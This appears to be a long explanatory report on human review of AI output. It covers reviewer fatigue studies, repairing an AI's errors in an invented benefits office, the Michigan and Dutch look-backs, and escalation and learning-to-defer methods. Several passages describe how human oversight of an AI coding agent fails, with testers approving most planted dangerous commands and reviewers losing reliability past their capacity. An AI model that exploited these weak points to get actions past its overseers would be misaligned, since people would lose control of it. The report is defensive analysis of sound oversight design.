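Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the catch rate could fall even if no tester got worse. For example, careful testers might catch 30% of such commands and hasty ones 5%, however long they have worked. If half of the testers who see the command early are careful, the early rate will be 17.5%. If only hasty testers click fast enough to reach 50 requests, the late rate will be 5%. Randomly choosing when each tester sees the command would help, provided everyone worked long enough to reach the late requests, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the timing.

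The company also doesn't report how many people saw the command late. If 20 did and one caught it, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in eight even with a true rate of 17%. If 300 did and the same share caught it, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

Even if the decline is real, it explains few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had caught the command at the early rate of 17%, about 874 would still have approved it, compared with the 910 who did.

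The setting was artificial, and it isn't obvious which way that affected the results. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care, but these testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. There are no figures for how often they refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they were unable to recognise the danger or unwilling to interrupt the work.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since the announcement promotes an automated check that replaces most permission requests. The company says this check blocked 89% of the same commands. It also says that ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and it takes the 97% as a sign of reflexive clicking. But as the company concedes, most requests are probably for safe commands, and a careful user would approve those too. Users may also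 reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

### Long sessions of reading mammograms

Breast screening provides much better evidence about missed errors, because a cancer that an expert overlooks is usually discovered later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women, read by 360 experts at 46 English centres. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, and about another 0.2% developed symptoms of it within three years.

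The experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, and the share of cancers they caught did not measurably fall as they went on. They also read faster and raised fewer false alarms. Average reading time fell from 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 60.6 at the 100th case and 55.1 at the 200th. The share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.69% and then 3.24%. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates is 28,400 recalls a year.

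The team had looked for this pattern before in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), using four years of records from seven readers at one centre. Recall rates were higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten, but there were too few cancers to study detection.

Norwegian data show a small decline in detection. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. They defined a batch as a run of readings without a 15-minute gap, and adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists:

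| Norwegian screening | 10th reading | 60th reading | 150th reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known cancers flagged | 88.6% | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| False alarms, share of all readings | 5.4% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Median reading time | 35 seconds | 27 seconds | 23 seconds |

For every 10,000 readings, a radiologist at the 150th position would raise about 110 fewer false alarms and detect about three fewer cancers than one at the 10th. These figures are for a single reader, but two radiologists read every woman's mammograms, so one may catch what the other misses.

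Backmann and colleagues could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so cancers that both missed are absent from the data. If two tired readers tend to overlook the same cancers late in a batch, the true decline is larger than the table shows. The order of the cases may also have exaggerated the decline. Radiologists could sort their lists, and some apparently heard about suspicious cases beforehand and read them first. The researchers therefore left the first three positions out of the adjusted analysis, but unlike the English researchers, they had no trial in which two readers saw the same cases in opposite orders.

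The English and Norwegian results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the English data, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further readings. Over 200 readings, this compounds to

$$0.998^{40} \approx 0.92$$

or a fall of about 8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%, so the English study rules out a collapse in detection but not a modest decline. Between the 10th and 150th readings, its estimate implies a fall of about 5%. The Norwegian radiologists' rate of detected cancers fell by about 7% over the same stretch, from 4.0 to 3.7 per thousand readings.

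Signal detection theory helps explain why detection and false alarms might fall together. With the Norwegian estimates, $d'$, which measures how well a reader tells cancer from normal tissue, is 2.83 at the 10th reading and 2.82 at the 150th, while the criterion rises from 0.21 to 0.33. On the theory's usual assumptions, the radiologists recognised cancer about as well as before but wanted more evidence before flagging it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues find a similar pattern in England and interpret it the same way. Experts initially recalled about 5% of women after an overnight break, compared with 4.7% when the analysis included breaks as short as 20 minutes, so a short break seems to undo only part of the shift.

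### Telephone nurses late in a shift

Callers to Sweden's 1177 health line speak to a nurse, who uses a five-level scale to rate how urgently they need in-person care. Andersson and colleagues collected data on 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. A journal accepted their hypotheses and methods before they saw the data, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave an interesting result.

They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, as a safe way to avoid further questioning, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. The main test used the early afternoon, when morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Calls reached the nurses in a nearly random order, but the morning nurses had already worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked about 0.6 hours and taken four.

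The two groups gave almost the same ratings. Morning-shift nurses rated calls 0.07 of a level higher on average (95% interval about zero to 0.15), and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher (interval 6% lower to 20% higher). A second test compared intense runs of calls before and after breaks. Before a break, when nurses should have been more tired, both outcomes moved slightly opposite to the prediction.

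Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation allowed for effects of ten levels or more on a five-level scale, which the data easily rule out. If the calculation had assumed effects of a few tenths of a level, the ratio for urgency in the overlap test would have been close to 1, which favours neither hypothesis. The intervals are a better guide, and they are consistent with a very small effect on urgency but not with one of much practical importance.

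Call length hardly changed either. Calls were slightly shorter late in a nurse's shift, but slightly longer just before a break than just after one. The researchers did not know the correct urgency of any call, so they could not count missed emergencies or false alarms. A tired nurse might overrate some calls and underrate others more often, and still give the same average rating.

In the same data, an ordinary daily pattern can easily be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues warn that this rise probably comes from changes in who calls and which clinics are open. Earlier studies interpreted similar patterns as decision fatigue, including a well-known study that found judges granted parole more often in the morning or after a meal.

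### Radiologists at a workshop and people who label photos

Another result seems to support a decline, but it is weaker evidence than the studies of screening and triage. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning, so their false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. English and Norwegian readers, by contrast, raised fewer false alarms as a session went on.

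This comparison uses time of day, which doesn't show how many mammograms a radiologist has already read, because someone starting at eleven has read no more than someone starting at eight. Mou and colleagues also don't report how many cancers the radiologists caught at each time, so the extra false alarms could reflect poorer judgment or a greater willingness to recall women.

Mou and colleagues also looked at CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 paid online workers each labelled 200 small photos of things like cats and ships. Their average accuracy was 94.9%. Nine workers passed the dataset's attention checks but were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first.

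Some workers in a group this large would show such a drop by luck. A worker with a constant accuracy of 85% would show one in about 1 of every 50 sessions, so 450 such workers would produce about nine cases. A worker of average accuracy would show one far less often. Some workers may also have seen harder photos in the second half. The nine selected workers show that large drops occur, but finding out whether people generally get worse would require the average change across all 2,571. Mou and colleagues needed only a few examples of changing accuracy to test software that decides when to consult a person.

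### Less time for each case

A rested reviewer can also miss errors because she has too little time, which a break would not fix. Suppose a caseworker in the invented benefits office has 400 minutes a day for 50 claims, or eight minutes each. If the number of claims doubles and the staff doesn't grow, she has four minutes for each, including the first one in the morning.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

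$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ is the time that a proper review of one item takes, and $C$ is the reviewers' total time. In the example, 100 claims would need 800 minutes and the caseworker has 400. She must leave half of the claims unread or read them all less thoroughly. Naito presents the formula as a hypothesis about institutions and has not fitted it to data.

The best evidence Naito cites for this effect concerns patent examiners. When examiners win certain promotions, their office allows them fewer hours for each application. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Validity measures whether decisions were right, which the study of AI-written code did not measure. But promoted examiners also have more experience, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect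 of having less time with the effect of seniority. Naito reports the direction of the changes but not their size.

Mammogram readers also spent less time on each case as a session went on, and detection fell slightly at most. But they chose to speed up and could still slow down for a difficult image, whereas an examiner with a fixed time allowance has to take extra time for a hard application from another one. In Backmann and colleagues' analysis, faster reading statistically accounted for only 17% of the fall in cancers detected, which suggests that speed was not the main cause.

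AI can increase time pressure on reviewers by making it easier to produce the work they must review. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Companies that use AI to write software may face a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines it in a longitudinal study of a "2x mandate" at an enterprise.

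### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways at once that no single comparison between them can isolate a cause:

| Work | Reviewers | What there was to catch | Stakes | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Programmers | An unknown number of defects | Real software | Approvals and comments |
| Anthropic's test | Paid professional testers | One planted command each | No real damage possible | Refusals of that command |
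| English screening | Qualified experts | Cancer in about 1 woman in 100 | Real patients | Cancers caught, recalls and speed |
| Norwegian screening | Radiologists | Known cancer in about 1 reading in 200 | Real patients | Cancers flagged, false alarms and speed |
| Swedish triage | Specialist nurses | An unknown number of emergencies | Real patients | Urgency ratings and usual choices |
| Radiology workshops | Radiologists | Cancers in test cases | No patient at risk | False alarms by time of day |
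| Photo labelling | Paid online workers | Every photo needed a label | Low | Accuracy |
| Patent examination | Professional examiners | Applications that deserved refusal | Real patents | Searches, grants and validity |

The findings conflict partly because they cover different time scales. The screening and triage studies tested whether performance changes within a session or a shift, while the code reviewers changed over months. None of these studies tracked people's catch rates for that long.

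The shift towards fewer alarms in screening has the best support. The English researchers saw it whichever order the cases came in and measured the change in the criterion directly, and the Norwegian figures are consistent with it. Backmann and colleagues suggest that readers become more reluctant to recall women because long runs of normal images lower their expectation of finding a cancer. Laboratory experiments show that people miss rare targets more often, but neither screening study varied the number of cancers to test this explanation.

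It is also uncertain why the loss of detection was clear only in Norway. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English experts recall women so readily that, when they become a little more reluctant, the women they stop recalling are mostly those with very faint signs. English experts also spend longer on each case. But the two countries' patients and screening intervals also differ, and the English confidence interval is so wide that the effect may be the same in both countries.

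The screening experts caught most cancers, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Cancers were about as rare among the mammograms as the planted command was in a long session of permission requests, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

Researchers have partly tested whether controlling one's own pace helps. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study that compared screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could work for up to an hour and choose when to stop. Both groups detected the same share of projected threats. Among 22 screeners, there was little sign of a decline at low and medium workloads, but one appeared at high workloads. This fits the idea that people cope with long sessions if they can slow down. Pace can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers could take as long as they liked over a request and still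 missed most of the commands.

Experts with real patients plausibly stay more alert than paid testers with nothing at risk, but this is untested. In most of these studies, the reviewers with more expertise also have more at stake. The radiology workshops partly separate the two, because qualified radiologists read cases there with no patient at risk. Their false alarms varied a good deal over a morning. A proper test of the effect of stakes would compare the same radiologists in the clinic and at a workshop after the same number of cases.

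Whether people form their own judgment or check an AI's output may matter more than any of this. The mammogram readers judged the images themselves, whereas the programmers and testers approved or rejected what an AI had already produced. The nurses were somewhere in between, because software guided them through a caller's symptoms, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how they used it. The screening results may therefore be too reassuring for an office whose caseworkers see a recommended payment before they open the file. None of the studies tested this by having the same people judge comparable cases with and without an AI's answer, early and late in a session. The benefits office could run this test by hiding the recommendation on a random half of its seeded cases.

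## Correcting the AI and reopening affected cases

Once the invented office confirms that the AI keeps making an error, such as reading yearly foreign pay as monthly, the office has to stop the AI from repeating it in new claims. It also has to find and correct the old claims that contain the error.

### Matching the repair to the cause

A wrong payment can have very different causes, and a repair that suits one may do nothing for another:

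| Cause | Example in the invented office | How to confirm it | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The form doesn't ask which period a pay figure covers | The AI gets the claim right once someone adds the period | Add the question to the form |
| Model weakness | The payslip gives the period, but the AI misreads it | The AI still fails with a complete file and clear instructions | Train the model on corrected examples, or replace it |
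| Bad instruction | The AI's instructions say to treat all pay as monthly | Old claims come out right under new wording | Rewrite the instruction |
| Broken tool | The tax-record search fails on accented names | A search for a record known to exist finds nothing | Repair the tool |
| Unclear policy | The rules don't settle whether a bonus counts as income | Careful re-reviewers keep disagreeing | Ask whoever is responsible for the rule to decide |

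Any of the first three could produce the misread salaries, so the office should test them one at a time. It should start with the form and the instructions, because they are easy to change and retraining can't supply a fact missing from the file. If the policy is unclear, retraining would only teach the AI one side of a disagreement.

A hasty repair can cause more errors than it fixes. If the office told the AI to divide all foreign pay by twelve, the change would correct most of the 270 errors in claims with yearly figures, but it would cause errors in most of the 570 claims with monthly figures that the AI now gets right.

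A lasting repair may take months, but in the meantime the office can stop relying on the AI for the affected claims. Its caseworkers already review every claim, so adding another sign-off would not be enough. The software could instead hide the AI's recommendation on claims with foreign documents, so that a caseworker who knows foreign payslips works out the payment herself. An office where the AI decides alone would suspend automatic decisions for those claims.

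Either measure works only if the software can recognise the affected claims when they arrive. If it can't distinguish yearly figures from monthly ones, the office has to withdraw all 1,000 foreign-income claims to protect the 400 with yearly figures. The office should keep the measure in place until the repaired AI has passed a test on fresh claims, even if the vendor announces a fix earlier.

### Measured repairs and their side effects

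Some researchers who search for weak slices also repair the model and measure it again. The software in *HiBug2* (earlier called DebugAgent) tags images with features such as an object's colour or pose. It finds the combinations on which a model does worst, then picks extra training images that match them. The paper compares this with adding the same number of images at random:

| Task | Score before | With random extra images | With images from the worst slices |
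|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Locating people's joints | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Detecting objects | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The comparison with random images matters because adding data often improves a model regardless of what the data contains. Random images produced 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained in the classification task, but 0.4 of the 3.2 gained in object detection. If a vendor adds foreign payslips to its training data and reports better overall accuracy, it hasn't shown that the payslips caused the improvement.

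In a smaller experiment, the researchers repaired a single slice, sitting white teddy bears, by training a model further on 20 matching images. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. It also rose slightly, from 84.0% to 86.2%, on weak slices that shared one of the two features. But it fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on data that didn't overlap with the slice, probably because the model had adapted too closely to the 20 images.

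A loss of that size can outweigh the gain. Suppose a repair cut the invented AI's error rate on foreign-income claims from 30% to 6%, but raised it by 3.8 percentage points on all other claims. The AI would make 240 fewer errors on foreign-income claims and 342 more on the rest, so its total would rise from 800 to 902. Errors that escape review would still drop, from 410 to about 379, because reviewers catch 60% of errors in ordinary claims and only 30% in foreign-income claims. The office would need separate figures for both groups and both kinds of error to know what the repair had done.

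In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested another kind of repair. Their software searches captions or medical reports for sentences describing what correctly classified images have and misclassified ones lack. A language model uses these sentences to propose features that the image model may depend on too heavily. For each feature, the software retrains only the image model's last layer on a balanced set of images with and without that feature. This produces several corrected versions, and each new image goes to the version whose feature fits it best.

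| Task | Weakest group, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | 69.1 → 91.4 | 88.2 → 93.1 |
| Blond hair in celebrity photos | 62.2 → 88.9 | 94.1 → 89.8 |
| Collapsed lungs on X-rays | 60.3 → 76.2 | 87.4 → 86.8 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 69.8 → 76.4 | 86.5 → 85.3 |
| Abnormalities on mammograms | 45.6 → 82.5 | 86.9 → 86.2 |

(The overall score is accuracy for the photos. For the medical images, it is AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it.)

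The X-ray model relied on chest drains, as described earlier. The repair greatly improved its results for patients without a drain and only slightly reduced its overall performance. The hair model's overall performance dropped more after its repair. It had used signs that a person was a woman as a clue to blond hair. Such a clue is often right, so a model that stops using it can get some easy cases wrong.

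In another test, on photos of cars with two misleading features, Ghosh and colleagues reduced the accuracy gap from 69.2 points to 3.8 when both features were present, but overall accuracy fell from 96.4% to 92.2%. A rival method kept overall accuracy at 95.2% and left a gap of 5.8 points, but it works only if the kinds of misleading feature are known in advance.

Both papers studied images, so the size of these gains and losses may be quite different for an AI that reads benefit claims.

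### Turning a fault into a permanent test

A repaired fault can return when the vendor updates the AI or someone rewrites its instructions. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which they run after every change to check that what worked before still works. *CASPER* (2026) applies regression testing to systems built on language models and proposes a way to choose which slices to test first.

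To test whether the AI still misreads salaries, the office could keep 60 re-reviewed claims with yearly figures, each with the right payment and a note of the original fault. The vendor must not train the AI on these claims, or it may pass because it has memorised them. The test also needs foreign claims with monthly figures, so that an AI that divides every figure by twelve will fail. When the benefit rules change, someone has to update the expected payments.

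If the office demanded a perfect score, it would reject good versions of the AI. Suppose the repaired AI still errs on 5% of claims with yearly figures, and the office rejects any later version that makes eight or more errors on the 60 test claims. A version with the same 5% error rate would fail about 1% of the time, while one whose error rate had risen to 20% would fail about 93% of the time.

To look for damage elsewhere, the office can run the old and new versions on several thousand ordinary claims and re-review only those on which the answers differ. This takes much less work than re-reviewing every claim, and it would reveal a loss like the one in the teddy bear experiment. The office can check for a broken tool even more simply, by having the software search each morning for a record that it should find under an accented name.

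### Choosing which old claims to reopen

A look-back reopens finished cases that a discovered fault may have affected. The office first has to date the fault. If the errors seem to begin with an update in March, it should also re-review some claims from February. Even if it finds no misread salaries among 30 claims with yearly figures, the fault could still have affected up to about 10% of such claims that month. The end date is the day the last recommendation from the faulty version left the queue, which may be some time after the repair.

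The office then writes an inclusion rule that staff can apply to every file from that period. It could reopen every accepted claim with foreign income documents, or only those with yearly figures. The table assumes that re-review is perfect, meaning that it finds every error and creates no new ones:

| Accepted claims in the invented office | Claims | Escaped errors | Claims re-reviewed for each error found |
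|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign income, yearly figure | 316 | 189 | 1.7 |
| Foreign income, monthly figure | 578 | 21 | 28 |
| All foreign income | 894 | 210 | 4.3 |
| All other claims | 8,506 | 200 | 43 |

The 894 accepted foreign-income claims contain 210 errors, or roughly one in four claims. The other 8,506 accepted claims contain 200, or roughly one in 43. The office can therefore find just over half of all escaped errors by reopening only the foreign-income claims, which are less than a tenth of its accepted claims. If re-reviewers missed a fifth of the 210 errors, they would find 168 and leave 42 in place.

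Under the narrower rule, the office would find 189 errors by reopening only 316 claims, but this saves work only if its database records the period. Otherwise someone has to open all 894 files to find the yearly figures, and might as well check the payments too. The office should also consider reopening the 106 foreign-income claims where caseworkers overrode the AI. About 16 of those overrides, or one in seven, were wrong, a far higher error rate than among the other 8,506 accepted claims.

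An office can reverse a whole class of decisions instead of re-reviewing each one. If each of the 894 decisions were a simple yes or no, reversing them all would correct 210 and make 684 correct ones wrong. Even reversing only the decisions on claims with yearly figures would correct 189 and make 127 wrong. The invented office should re-review, because the payslips are still in the files. Reversing a whole class makes more sense when almost every decision was wrong, when the evidence no longer exists, or when the way the office reached its decisions makes them all invalid.

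People whose claims the office reopens need a letter that explains what went wrong, whether they have to do anything and how they can dispute the result. Before reopening claims, the office should decide what to do about any overpayments it discovers. It also has to trace other decisions that depended on the incorrect decision. A claimant whose income it recorded at twelve times the true amount may have lost help with rent, or received a penalty for failing to declare earnings.

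### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan switched to an automated system for unemployment claims, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including cases dating back to 2007. A look-back that selected cases by claim date rather than decision date would have missed the older ones.

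MiDAS appears to have applied fixed rules rather than a model trained on past cases. Michigan Capitol Confidential, reporting on a later audit, refers to "rules established in MiDAS", and the best-documented fault was a fixed calculation that spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the other seven. The calculation would give her $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so she would seem to have worked while claiming. The invented AI made the same kind of error, treating a total for one period as if it described another.

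Appeals and state audits exposed the problem. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal and that many people never received notice of the accusation. People had 30 days to contest a finding. If they didn't, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. One audit recommended that the agency better explain why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

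The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. It first reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A congressman called for a review of the rest, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, and the agency agreed to continue.

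The next group was about 28,000 findings in which people had played some part. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency said that it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Human involvement went with a lower error rate, but almost half of the findings still failed. (The two groups may also have contained different kinds of case.)

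Findings based on averaged wages accounted for 72% of these reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied wages week by week, which employers often failed to do. A reversal therefore meant that the evidence no longer supported the accusation, and didn't always prove that the person was innocent. Under a narrower rule that reopened only findings based on averaged wages, the agency would have missed the other 28% of reversals, or about 1,900 people's cases if each person had one reversal.

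WKAR (2017) reported that by August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000 of them. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) put the refunds at more than $20.8 million, an average of about $470 per reversed case. The agency finished the review two years after it stopped the automatic decisions, and it was still paying the refunds.

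### Dutch checks on student grants

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk score to help choose whose address to check. *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a March letter to parliament from the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, says the system followed fixed rules, did not learn from data and used no AI. The system gave more risk points to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. DUO staff then worked through the resulting list and chose students for home visits, which an outside firm carried out.

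The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the pattern became public in June 2023 through an investigation by journalists at NOS op 3 and Investico, and that the government stopped the risk scoring at once. DUO switched to random checks. The ministry accepted that these would find less misuse and send inspectors to more honest students.

A later study by the foundation Algorithm Audit found that the score marked students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff then picked them for home visits six times as often. The ministry's *Studiefinanciering* letter of November 2024 reports no sign that individual officials did this deliberately, and suggests that work instructions, such as one exempting student houses from visits, may have contributed. Correcting only the score would therefore have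 left much of the disparity.

DUO had also drawn random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. When researchers eventually analysed the samples, they found that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. An earlier analysis could have shown this years before.

The government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had come from the risk-based checks, about 10,000 students' cases, without reviewing them again. A court in Overijssel had annulled one penalty in October 2024 because the evidence came from a discriminatory selection, and the same reasoning applied to the other cases. DUO could also no longer establish where a student had lived years before, and the minister expected reversing all the cases to cost less than reviewing each one. Inspectors had found misuse in roughly a third of home visits, so some of the penalised students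 had broken the rules, and the minister acknowledged that they would get money too.

The ministry estimated that the reversals would cost more than €47 million, plus €14 million to carry them out. Students who had lost the larger grant because of the reversed decisions but had stayed registered at the same address would receive it after all.

DUO began the first reversals in September 2025 and expects to finish in 2028, according to the ministry's *Studiefinanciering* letter of April 2026. The letter also sets out a compensation scheme that should run until 2030. About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty will be offered €500 each. The 10,000 who received a penalty will be offered €2,000 each plus interest, or an individual assessment if they refuse that amount. The scheme should cost €80 million, about half of it for administration.

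The ministry also had to move the start date back. DUO had tried out the same risk-based selection between 2009 and 2012, and the ministry concluded that those cases were legally no different. Up to 4,000 more students had home visits in those years. DUO's records don't identify them precisely, so they have to come forward themselves.

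## Changing the amount and arrangement of human review

Even a repaired AI makes some errors, and the office relies on its caseworkers to catch them. How many they catch depends partly on how much work the office gives them and how it arranges that work.

### Fitting the work to the time

The number of cases multiplied by the minutes each needs must not exceed the minutes reviewers have. Suppose the invented benefits office receives 400 claims in a week and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing every claim properly would take 40 hours. If the caseworkers have only 30 hours, they can properly review 300 claims.

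The office could spend six minutes on each of 300 claims and leave 100 unreviewed, or spend four and a half minutes on each of the 400. If the AI errs on 8% of claims and a six-minute review catches half of its errors, reviewing 300 random claims would catch 12 of the 32 errors. Shorter reviews of all 400 would do better only if they caught more than 37.5%. If the office could pick 100 low-risk claims to skip, with only two errors among them, six-minute reviews of the rest would catch 15 errors. The shorter reviews would then have to catch about 47% to match that, close to the 50% that six-minute reviews catch. The office would still need to review a sample of the skipped claims to notice if their error rate rose.

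Hiring raises the limit, but Naito argues that it only delays the problem if the workload grows by a fixed percentage every year. For a growth rate $g$, doubling the staff gains

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. That is 2.6 years at 30% growth and 14 years at 5%. Naito's argument concerns work that anyone can submit in almost unlimited amounts, such as patent applications. Only so many people can claim a benefit, so hiring may be enough for the invented office.

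Caseworkers could also check only part of each file. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scores all ten, and a formula chooses which ones to ask people about. The formula favours aspects where people's judgments vary in ways that the AI's scores don't track, and where this variation affects the final result. If the AI's scores are always too high by the same amount, little human help is needed, because a simple correction removes the bias.

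Tan and colleagues predicted a conference submission's average score almost as accurately from human judgments on three aspects as from judgments on all ten. They used up to 3,408 old submissions, and a language model extracted the judgments from existing reviews, so nobody reviewed three aspects instead of ten. If the benefits office could safely cut half of its reviews to three minutes, say by checking only the pay period and household size, it could review all 400 claims in 30 hours.

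### When more escalation makes things less safe

Escalation means sending a case or action to a person instead of letting the AI's output stand. Escalating more seems safer but uses more of the reviewer's attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing a person's approval or a block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

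The reviewer's reliability at review number $\ell$ was

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

where $C$ is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions to escalate that let the least danger through:

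| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger missed at that rate | Danger missed if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At 64%, the reviewer sees 80 of the 125 actions. If she also sees the other 45, she catches a few more dangerous actions among them, but she reaches other dangerous actions later, when she is less reliable.

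Turan assumed the decline in reliability rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The assumed decline is also steep. The simulated reviewer loses four-fifths of its reliability within 40 reviews after reaching capacity, whereas the mammogram readers described earlier lost little or none over much longer sessions. The percentages missed also don't indicate how many a real workplace would miss, because the risk scores were poor on these hard cases and a real reviewer would make mistakes from the start.

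The order of review also affects which policy is safest. If the simulated reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, extra escalations would go to the end of the queue and couldn't affect the earlier reviews. She would catch at least a fifth of the dangerous actions among those extra escalations, instead of none, so escalating everything would be the safest policy. A benefits office can sort its claims by risk, but a programmer whose agent stops and waits for each approval usually can't do the same with the agent's actions.

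### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method of training software to decide whether the AI or a person should handle each case. The person decides the cases she receives, and nobody reviews the ones the AI keeps. In the basic version, the software sends case $x$ to the person when

$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) \ge P(\text{AI right} \mid x)$$

In the invented office, this would send human reviewers the foreign-income claims with yearly pay figures, which the AI gets right only 32.5% of the time.

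Most such methods assume that a person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases the person has handled so far. It makes each choice using both the case and this count, because sending her a case now also makes her less accurate later. The training looks for the rule $\pi$ that achieves

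$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(\text{decision } t \text{ is right})\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad d_l \le \text{share of cases sent to the person} \le d_u$$

The limits $d_l$ and $d_u$ control how much work she gets, and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, gives later cases less weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images with simulated people, whose accuracy first rose as they warmed up and then fell. They measured average accuracy over every possible division of the work, from all cases to the person to all cases to the AI. FALCON beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. On one set of everyday photos, they also varied how quickly the simulated people tired:

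| Simulated person | FALCON | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

The advantage of dividing the work between the person and the AI grows with the amount of fatigue the researchers assume. In the "rapid" case, the person's accuracy drops from above 90% to below 50% within 80 photos, while the AI is right on 65% throughout, so it is clearly better to use the person while she is fresh and the AI afterwards. When the person stays accurate, dividing the work is no better than leaving it all to one of them.

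In the paper's section on "real-world human studies", Zhang and colleagues used simulated experts rather than people. They took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied the same decline to simulated experts reading images of colon tissue. FALCON again did best. The curve makes the assumed fatigue more realistic, but the performance is still simulated, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion.

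Mou and colleagues track the person's recent correctness instead of her workload. Their software learns from sequences of cases and, where it can, takes into account whether her last answer was right. The aim is to minimise the total number of errors over the sequence:

$$\min \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r_t)\,\mathbb{1}(\text{AI wrong on case } t) + r_t\,\mathbb{1}(\text{person wrong on case } t)\big]$$

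Here $r_t$ is 1 if the software sends case $t$ to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it. In principle, this method can follow any change in her accuracy, including a recovery after lunch. FALCON's count only goes up during a session.

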